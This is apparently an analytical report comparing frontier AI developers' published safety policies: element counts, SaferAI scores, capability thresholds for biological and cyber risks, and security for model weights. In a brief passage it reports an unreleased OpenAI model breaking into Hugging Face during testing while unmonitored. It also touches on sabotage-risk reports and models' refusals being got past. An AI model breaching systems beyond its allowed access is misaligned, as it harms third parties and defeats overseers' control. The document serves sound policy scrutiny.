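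Counting elements is most clearly misleading for Magic and NVIDIA. Magic's policy has seven elements and NVIDIA's has five, but NVIDIA scores 16% to Magic's 11%, mainly because NVIDIA's policy has more on governance.

The stricter rule for halting conditions, which requires both a trigger and a firm duty to stop, lowers the correlation between the rankings to 0.80. Under that rule, G42, which the graded assessment ranks third, loses an element, and Magic, which it ranks tenth, gains one. The strict rule is useful, but it applies to only two elements, so a policy can satisfy it and still be weak on everything else.

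### How other graders rank the policies

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a different way to grade. It has seven criteria, each with three indicators:

- Credibility: would the policy, if followed, keep risks to an acceptable level?
- Robustness: does it account for uncertainty?
- Feasibility: how hard are the commitments to meet?
- Compliance: how likely is the company to meet them?
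- Empowerment: do the people who implement the policy have the power to do so?
- Transparency: can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- External scrutiny: do third parties examine the policy?

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. They could do this through a survey, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again) or an audit with access to confidential information. The grades in the paper are samples for five unnamed policies, so they can't be used to rank the real policies.

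The rubric would probably put the policies in a different order. Credibility and compliance concern whether the promises would work and whether the company will keep them, so a long, firm policy could still get an F for either. The grades also depend partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes, which might help a small developer with weaker models. The paper doesn't weight the seven criteria, although it says they are unlikely to be equally important. Each policy therefore gets seven separate grades, and one policy clearly ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every criterion.

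These questions are closer to what most readers want to know but much harder to answer from a document. The rubric's listed limitations include criteria that are difficult to measure objectively and grades that may be hard to tell apart.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies. Its four indicators on safety frameworks match SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI supplied underlying evidence. An independent panel of experts did the grading without fixed weights, so each reviewer could emphasise whatever seemed most important. The institute then averaged their grades.

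| Developer | Elements present (of 9) | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |

The panel ranks the companies in the same order as SaferAI, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This only weakly confirms SaferAI's ranking, because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The spacing differs more than the order. SaferAI's scores have a 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta, while the panel's grades fall one step at a time from Anthropic to Meta.

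By the index's cut-off date, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all replaced the versions that SaferAI scored, so some differences may reflect changes to the policies. Such changes probably don't explain why Anthropic's B− in the index sounds far better than its 34% from SaferAI, since reviewers criticised the company for retreating from its promise to pause. The more likely reason is that a panel using its own judgement gives higher marks than scorers using a checklist that takes off marks for every missing detail.

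Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch's older rating, which also counts work outside the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta does better when only the policies are compared because its policy includes more on how harm could occur and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language.

### What the percentages leave open

Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. A company would score well even if it clearly defined capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or if it promised outside audits and then chose auditors who lacked expertise or independence. In this respect the assessment is a more detailed form of presence coding, and a company could raise its score by describing its existing practices at greater length.

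A single percentage also combines several qualities. xAI scores 50% and Microsoft 25% on the criterion for halting development, although xAI writes only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, while Microsoft says it will pause if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. Microsoft seems to lose marks for a vague trigger. The criterion also rewards a description of how the company would withdraw a deployed model, which may have helped xAI. Both considerations are reasonable, but the score would mislead someone who wanted to know which company had made the firmer promise.

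The weights are judgements too, and the middle of the ranking depends on them. Leaving out governance and weighting the other three dimensions equally moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and puts Google DeepMind in a tie with Meta for third place. Giving governance double weight moves Google DeepMind down to seventh, behind Microsoft and Amazon.

Counting elements also gives them weights, though these are easier to overlook. Halting deployment and halting development are two of METR's nine elements, or 22% of a simple count. In the SaferAI assessment, one criterion covers both and is worth 3.25% of the total. That seems low for what is arguably the most important promise a safety policy can make, but a company can only act on that promise if its tests, thresholds and decision-making work, and most of the other criteria concern those.

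### A benchmark from other industries

The framework behind SaferAI's criteria combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. Stelling and colleagues call it an aspirational benchmark and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The main argument for scoring AI companies against standards from other dangerous industries is that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same kind of assurance from both. Those industries learned much of what they know from accidents. If an AI accident could be irreversible or global, AI companies can't rely on learning that way, so it makes sense to borrow what others have already learned. An outside benchmark also stays the same when AI companies change their policies. If all twelve weakened their promises together, these scores would fall, while a comparison with the AI industry's own best practice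 might show no change.

The main argument against the benchmark is that AI companies may not yet be able to do what it requires. One criterion, on which all twelve policies score 0%, requires a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity. Airlines can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flights, but no one has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so a precise figure might only be a guess presented as a measurement.

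Such criteria explain only part of the low scores, however. The nine on which no company scores above 10% together carry about 13% of the weight. Without them, Anthropic's total would rise from 34% to about 39%.

The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where even a policy with every company's best provisions would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. The objection is much weaker for governance, where such a combined policy would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company can appoint them without a new science of AI risk.

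## What does each policy mean by a capability threshold?

METR's December 2025 table lists nine policies with capability thresholds. xAI's entry is doubtful because its limits concern what a model answers rather than what it can do. The other eight companies all describe a level of ability that calls for action, but the level differs between companies.

A threshold can have up to five parts: the risk domain (such as biological weapons), the kind of person the model would help, the baseline for measuring that help, the severity of the harm, and how the company decides that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology includes the first three in one sentence. A model reaches it by giving "novices" meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with tools available in 2021.

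The table gives the biological thresholds from the policy texts that METR quotes. A second Anthropic row covers version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which METR's index still listed as the latest in November 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Where a policy has several levels, the row gives the one closest to helping a non-expert make a known weapon. "Not stated" means that the threshold itself doesn't include the detail, though the company may define a term or name a test elsewhere.

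| Policy and date | Domain | Who gets help | Baseline | Severity | Test or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical, biological | The same | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None fixed in advance |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Biological, chemical | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Severe harm" | Not stated |
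| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" | Reference scenarios, no score |
| Magic 1.0 (July 2024) | Biological | Non-experts | Not stated | A "viable pandemic agent" | A coding benchmark triggers further tests |
| Meta 1.1 (February 2025) | Chemical, biological | Actors with low or moderate skill | Other means, implied by "uniquely enable" | "Catastrophic outcome" | Threat scenarios, no score |
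| G42 (February 2025) | Biological | A person with only introductory biology | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | CBRN | Medium-skilled actors, such as people with a STEM education | Not stated | Not stated | Four descriptive levels |
| Amazon (February 2025) | CBRN | People who are not subject experts | Public research and existing tools | "Severe public safety risks" | Not stated |
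| xAI (August 2025) | Biological, chemical | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced these versions, so their rows show what METR coded and may not match the current wording.

### Who gets help, and how much harm follows

The policies describe similar people in different words. Someone with an undergraduate science degree has a "basic technical background" in Anthropic's policy and is "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's. The same person would probably count as a "novice" in OpenAI's. The choice of person affects how early a threshold applies. A model that helped only trained biologists make a known weapon would reach Microsoft's "medium" level but not OpenAI's "High".

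Specifying the kind of person a model must help still leaves open how many such people it must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so two careful evaluators could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

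The severity of the harm varies even more. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers risks that include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. These numbers closely follow California's law, which also counts serious injuries. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in other documents.

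Google DeepMind is the only one of the nine to define its biological threshold by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, the added expected harm is (0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000, or 20 deaths a year. An attack of that size is plainly severe, but 20 expected deaths a year might not be, and the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could refer to either. Still, unlike most of the others, this wording accounts for likelihood as well as ability.

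### One model, nine thresholds

A hypothetical new model, with its safeguards switched off, helps novices make a known biological weapon capable of killing thousands. Novices would do clearly better with it than with the tools of 2021, but several rival developers have already released models that give anyone the same help. The table shows how each policy, in the version METR coded, applies to this case.

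| Policy | Does the model cross the threshold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | It significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, and the wording has no exception for what rivals offer |
| OpenAI | Yes, "High" | The baseline is 2021, so rival models don't count |
| Google DeepMind | Probably | The baseline excludes all generative AI, but the added harm must reach "severe scale" |
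| G42 | Probably | It helps a beginner develop a weapon, if the novices include people with only introductory biology |
| Microsoft | Probably, "high" or above | It gives a medium-skilled actor meaningful uplift |
| Magic | Depends on the weapon | The agent must be capable of causing a pandemic |
| Amazon | Depends on the baseline | Rival models may count as "existing tools" |
| xAI | Depends on refusals | Only the share of restricted queries that it answers matters |
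| Meta | Not "critical" | It doesn't "uniquely enable" anything that rivals already enable |

Anthropic and OpenAI would clearly have to act, and Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft probably would. Meta would not have to stop development, but it might have to withhold the model, because its lower threshold, "high", depends on how much uplift a model gives towards a threat scenario. Even that requirement may not apply, because the March 2025 text of its policy excludes models that only match the most capable ones, and this model might be no better than its rivals overall.

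Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and its example of a tool is internet search. If a rival's chatbot also counts as a publicly available tool, a new model that helps no more than the chatbot does not cross the threshold, and Amazon has no duty to apply further safeguards. If Amazon compares the model only with search engines and published papers, the same model could well cross it. Amazon had not changed its policy by September 2026, so it is still unclear which comparison applies.

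Magic's policy uses a coding benchmark to trigger further evaluations, so a model that was strong in biology but weak at programming might never be tested for dangerous biological knowledge. The benchmark probably made sense as an early warning for Magic's own products, which are coding models, but it would make less sense for a general chatbot.

xAI could deploy the model if it refused at least 96% of restricted queries, however useful its answers would be to someone who got past the refusals. Conversely, a much weaker model that answered one query in ten would fail, even if its answers were wrong.

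### Should rivals' models count?

There is a reasonable case for counting them. If would-be attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one company's safeguards may inconvenience legitimate biologists without preventing any attacks. Anthropic argues more broadly in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

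But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Suppose that 1% of novices who tried could make a weapon with 2021 tools, that each new model adds one percentage point, and that companies treat an increase of five points as material. With a fixed 2021 baseline, the fifth model crosses the threshold, because 6% of novices would now succeed. If each company compares its model only with the previous release, no model crosses the threshold, even though the tenth brings the success rate to 11%.

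A fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time. To measure uplift over 2021 tools, a company needs a comparison group that works without modern AI, but ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a later baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would have to recruit in that world.

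OpenAI and Anthropic both define their thresholds without reference to rivals, then consider rivals when deciding how to respond. OpenAI has a clause on adjusting its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it could invoke that clause for the imaginary model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against known weapons whatever other companies do. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals already pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them. If that argument is a major part of the justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

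This order seems better than including rivals in the baseline. The company may still release the model, but it first has to acknowledge that the model is dangerous, and outsiders can then judge its reasons for going ahead. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" or the looser reading of Amazon's wording, the company might have nothing to acknowledge.

### Which dangers have thresholds?

METR also lists the dangers that each of the twelve policies covers. Grouped by domain, its December 2025 entries look like this:

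| Risk domain | Policies that cover it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All except Cohere | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | All except Naver and Cohere (which covers malware) | 10 |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon | 6 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI | 4 |
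| Manipulation | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | Cohere, NVIDIA | 2 |

METR calls automated AI research one of the three most common threat models, but only half of the policies cover it. Meta says it could enhance a model's other abilities but doesn't treat it as a danger in its own right.

A policy can also cover a danger without setting a threshold for it. All nine policies that get a "yes" for capability thresholds cover cyberattacks, but only seven have a threshold for them. The exceptions, in the versions METR coded, are Anthropic's, which only listed cyber operations for investigation, and xAI's, which relied on the company's basic refusal policy because outside assessments had placed its models below human professionals at hacking. A table with a separate entry for each domain would show this difference.

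Anthropic's policy has changed since the version in the table. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is for cyberattacks, and neither weapons threshold mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. Using this version in the table would lower the count for cyberattacks to nine and the count for nuclear and radiological weapons to five, and would raise the count for loss of control to five.

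OpenAI now has two lists of risks. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and made nuclear and radiological threats a research category, for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers the four risks that the European Code of Practice specifies: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Some of this coverage is limited. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. It also says that it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

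### The three policies without thresholds

METR gives no reasons for coding Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA as "no", but it defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that calls for new mitigations, which suggests what the reasons are.

NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use, so two equally able models can fall into different categories. Some of the harms in Cohere's policy, such as discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, don't begin at any particular level of ability, because a weak model can produce both. Naver's policy does have numerical triggers, but reaching one only means that Naver must test the model again, and the policy doesn't specify what result would be dangerous. Naver replaced this policy in July 2026, so its entry may be out of date.

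The SaferAI assessment partly supports METR's division. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have the three lowest scores of the twelve. But Microsoft, which METR gives a "yes", scored only two points higher than NVIDIA, and even a policy that combined every company's best provisions would score 28%. The gap between having thresholds and not having them is much smaller than the gap between the best existing thresholds and what SaferAI was looking for.

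### How does a company know that a model has crossed?

Stelling and colleagues want each threshold to pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might promise that if a quarter of novices in a trial complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, the model must withstand a set number of hours of expert attempts to get past its safeguards. The company should also explain why meeting the safeguard condition keeps the remaining risk below a stated maximum. The researchers found that every company scored below 25% on defining that maximum, and that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

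Microsoft responds that descriptive thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of how to assess these risks is still developing. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first policy required tests to leave a sixfold buffer before a model reached a dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement for informal estimates. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and its most accurate tests changed frequently.

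Thresholds defined with numbers can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic had to clarify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays the same. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

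Flexible thresholds give outsiders little to check. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, which it defined as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A less candid company could have used the same discretion to say only that the model was below the threshold.

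OpenAI uses both test scores and judgement to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, it first runs tests with preset performance levels that indicate when a model may have done so. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI then considers expert testing and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment". It has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

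This last rule made a difference in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and has no score attached. Even without proof that Astra had reached it, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, 25 days later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, the precautions might have come almost a month later.

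Such judgement can fail, as it did the same summer when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule of acting whenever danger can't be ruled out only helps if someone suspects the danger, which is a reason to require some fixed tests that a company must run whatever it expects to find.

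Descriptive thresholds can be measurable, and Stelling and colleagues accept qualitative conditions as long as someone can check them. For example, "Novices in a supervised trial complete every step without expert help" would qualify, but "material uplift" does not. The European Code also requires risk tiers to be measurable, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company always has another threshold to watch for. This requirement has become urgent for OpenAI, which signed the Code, because Astra met the "Critical" threshold, and the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording. OpenAI needs to write a further tier unless the full framework it gives to regulators already has one. It announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the thresholds of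 April 2025.

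## What does each policy promise about securing model weights?

METR finds that eleven of the twelve policies, all except Naver's, include model weight security, but its definition sets no minimum level of protection.

Weights are worth stealing because they are the product of costly training. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and computing power to run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. RAND puts the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer also can't take back a leaked copy, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which this had happened to one of the most capable models of its time.

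### Security levels defined by the attacker

A promise of strong security means little unless it is clear which attackers it should stop. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then grouped the defences into five levels, each including all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
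|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
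| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. It also said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A company that promises SL4 therefore specifies the attackers it aims to stop more clearly than the measures it will take.

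### What the eleven companies promise

In the versions METR coded, Anthropic, G42 and xAI name the attackers that their security should stop. Anthropic's promise applies once a model needs its ASL-3 protections, which it requires for models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The company must be "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

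Version 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers it covers. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. METR's excerpt lists employees among the attackers but leaves out this exception.

G42 defines its own four security levels. At level 2, theft by any malicious individual or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, should be highly unlikely. Levels 3 and 4 both require security that resists concerted attempts with state support, in almost the same words, so it is hard to tell what level 4 adds. In its August 2025 policy, xAI sets a single target for all its models and claims its security is "sufficient" to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor".

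Magic belongs in this group too, though its promise also depends on its models' capabilities. If they prove proficient in the dangerous areas its policy covers, Magic promises to harden its security and restrict internal access to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors".

Google DeepMind recommends a security level, in line with RAND's, for each of its capability thresholds. It recommends level 2 for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation; level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research; and level 4 for models that could automate it. It says the whole field must adopt level 4, so that recommendation is more a proposal to the industry than a promise.

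OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta describe controls that get stricter as models become more dangerous:

- OpenAI requires six groups of practices for models at its "High" threshold, including access management and auditing. At "Critical" it requires further controls during development, which it doesn't specify.
- Microsoft protects high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", with measures such as encrypted weights. For critical-risk models it lists measures that will "likely" be appropriate, including tamper-resistant workstations.
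- Meta limits access to a core research team at "high" risk and to a small number of experts at "critical". At "critical", however, it promises protection against hacking only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a qualification that it doesn't make at "high".

Amazon promises security measures when a model crosses a threshold, but mostly describes measures it already has, down to the encryption standard and the hardware tokens engineers use to log in. Cohere lists ordinary company security, such as malware protection and access controls, and adds that it restricts access to unreleased weights even more tightly. NVIDIA promises in a single sentence to "initially" restrict the weights to essential personnel and ensure "rigorous security protocols" when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment.

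For a model that could help non-experts make a biological weapon, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 security, and RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Microsoft promises protection against insiders at the comparable threshold, while Anthropic promised it only against unsophisticated ones. A disgruntled employee with the right skills might be able to steal the model from one company but not another, even if both kept their promises.

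### What has changed since

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, is much more detailed. xAI will keep a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored actors, and will review it every year. It also names measures, such as encrypting the weights and monitoring for unauthorised transfers, and bases its security on a US government standard, NIST 800-171.

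RAND includes that standard among its measures for SL3, the level below the one meant for state-sponsored groups. xAI now aims to stop more kinds of attacker, but it no longer claims that its security is sufficient against any particular one.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, including the ASL-3 security controls. That is enough for a "yes" under METR's definition, although the details are in other documents, such as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. Its own plan for automated AI research includes "moonshot" projects to find defences against the best-resourced attackers.

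Google DeepMind's April 2026 version adds a heightened standard called "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The wording above may also be out of date for Microsoft and Meta.

### A "yes" in one study and a zero in the other

Stelling and colleagues score weight security in two places. One criterion asks whether a company sets a security target for each of its capability thresholds. A separate group of criteria asks what measures the company describes and whether it shows that they are enough. Here are the results for eight of the twelve policies:

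| Policy | Security targets | Described measures |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 34% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 40% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

The policies rank very differently in the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.21. OpenAI describes its practices in some detail but doesn't state what level of protection would be sufficient, so it comes joint last on targets and joint third on measures. G42 leads on targets because it specifies the attackers for each level. But its top two levels are nearly identical, so the 90% score from SaferAI, which helped write the policy, looks generous. Those levels also require protection that RAND places at SL4 or above, and the score doesn't depend on whether G42 can provide it.

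Amazon has the highest score for measures, 74%, because its account of its security fills nearly three pages. Precise description counts for 60% of this score and proof that the measures are sufficient for 40%. Amazon scored 50% for proof, the highest of the twelve, because it used formal methods to verify some of its measures. Its total implies a score of 90% for description (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74).

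The line between a target and a measure is not always clear. Stelling and colleagues count Meta's limit on who can access the weights as a target, which helps explain its 75% score. If they had counted it as a measure, Meta's two scores would probably have been closer.

xAI gets a "yes" from METR and 0% for measures from Stelling and colleagues, on the same version of its policy. METR looks for a statement about preventing unauthorised access, and xAI's claim that its security can stop a motivated non-state actor qualifies. Stelling and colleagues look for a description of the security itself, and xAI wrote only that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards". The same sentence earns partial credit as a target because it names an attacker, but not much because xAI sets no higher target for more dangerous models.

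Both results are a little extreme even by the studies' own rules. METR defines the element as "measures", but xAI described an outcome. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, xAI's brief assurance seems closer to 10% than to 0%.

### The same row under three rules

Three rules for a "yes" show how much this row of METR's table depends on the coding:

1. Any mention: the policy contains a statement about protecting weights from unauthorised access.
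2. Attacker or level: the company names a kind of attacker that its security should stop, or a level defined by attackers. "Insider and external threats" doesn't count, because that covers everyone.
3. Rises with capability: the company promises or recommends stronger security once a model reaches a higher level of dangerous ability.

The table applies them to the versions METR coded.

| Policy | Any mention | Attacker or level | Rises with capability |
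|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | No | No |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 8 |

Under the first rule, 83% of pairs of policies get the same result. The second rule splits the policies six and six, so only 45% of pairs match, and under the third 52% do. Only five policies pass all three rules.

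Two entries under the third rule are close calls. Amazon passes because it promises to implement security measures when a model crosses a threshold, even though the measures it describes are already in place. NVIDIA fails because its measures apply when a model has frontier capabilities in general, not when it has become dangerous. Accepting NVIDIA would raise the count to nine, and rejecting Amazon would lower it to seven.

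Anthropic's current policy is harder to code than the old one. It passes the second rule only if a recommendation to the whole industry counts, or if the coder looks up which attackers ASL-3 covers. It passes the third only if research projects count as stronger security. A strict coder would answer "no" to both, and those two changes alone would lower the totals to five and seven.

### Should companies have to publish the details?

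A company may have good reason to write less about security than about most of METR's other elements. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share some information about their security, and one of its SL4 measures is to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive. A company with excellent security that follows this practice could therefore score poorly if policies are scored on the measures they describe.

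The public also knows little about the level of security companies have actually reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

Secrecy doesn't justify saying nothing, though. Amazon probably gives little away by naming its encryption standard, since good encryption stays secure even when attackers know which method it uses. California's law also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. (METR's definition covers access but not modification.)

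But even a detailed public account can't show how secure a company is overall. RAND lists encryption and hardware login keys at its lower security levels, and confidential computing at SL4. Confidential computing, which Amazon says its systems support, protects data while a computer is processing it. A reader can't average these measures into a level, because an attacker could bypass all of these protections by stealing one forgotten copy of the weights from a less secure server.

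Publishing a specific security target helps outsiders more than it helps thieves. If a company says its security should stop organised criminals, an auditor can hire experts to attack as such a group would, then report whether they got the weights while keeping the details confidential. A promise of "appropriate" security is much harder to test because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure.

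Stelling and colleagues partly allow for this. A company's score for outside verification replaces its score for published measures and proof when the verification score is higher. This raised none of the twelve companies' scores. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned outside verification of their security measures, and each scored 25% for it, below the 40% it already had. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer frameworks still sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

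Anthropic now has a procedure that could let outsiders scrutinize its security while keeping sensitive details secret. Outside reviewers read a nearly unredacted version of its risk report, which covers security, and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The review is mandatory only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model's ability to help novices make biological weapons would not by itself make the review mandatory.

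xAI, which scored zero for its measures in 2025, now combines named attackers with outside checks known as SOC 2 Type II evaluations. These examine whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of time. They don't test whether the controls would stop the state-sponsored attackers that xAI names.

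## What lies behind the elements that every policy contains?

METR gives all twelve policies a "yes" for deployment mitigations, accountability and updating, so the presence of these elements doesn't distinguish one policy from another. Removing all three from METR's table would lower every company's total by three and leave the companies in the same order.

The three elements that every policy contains make the weaker policies look more complete. Cohere's policy has four of the nine elements, which are these three and model weight security. Excluding the three would lower Cohere's share from 44% (four of nine) to 17% (one of six), while Anthropic's would stay at 100%.

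No company published a policy without mentioning safeguards or oversight. This agreement is recent, though, and depends partly on how METR read the texts. METR still marked three of these 36 entries "no" in March 2025, and only one of the three companies issued a new version of its policy before METR changed the entry.

### Safeguards: a list, a standard or a process

The passages that METR quotes for deployment mitigations do quite different jobs.

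Cohere mostly lists techniques: blocklists, classifiers that detect unsafe outputs, filters against malicious prompts, and human review. Amazon's longer list covers screening training data, training models towards the desired behaviour, moderating user inputs and model outputs, making models resistant to harmful fine-tuning (further training by a customer), and having a procedure for incidents. An auditor could check that each technique exists, but neither list specifies how well the techniques have to work, so a filter that catches only one dangerous request in ten would still count.

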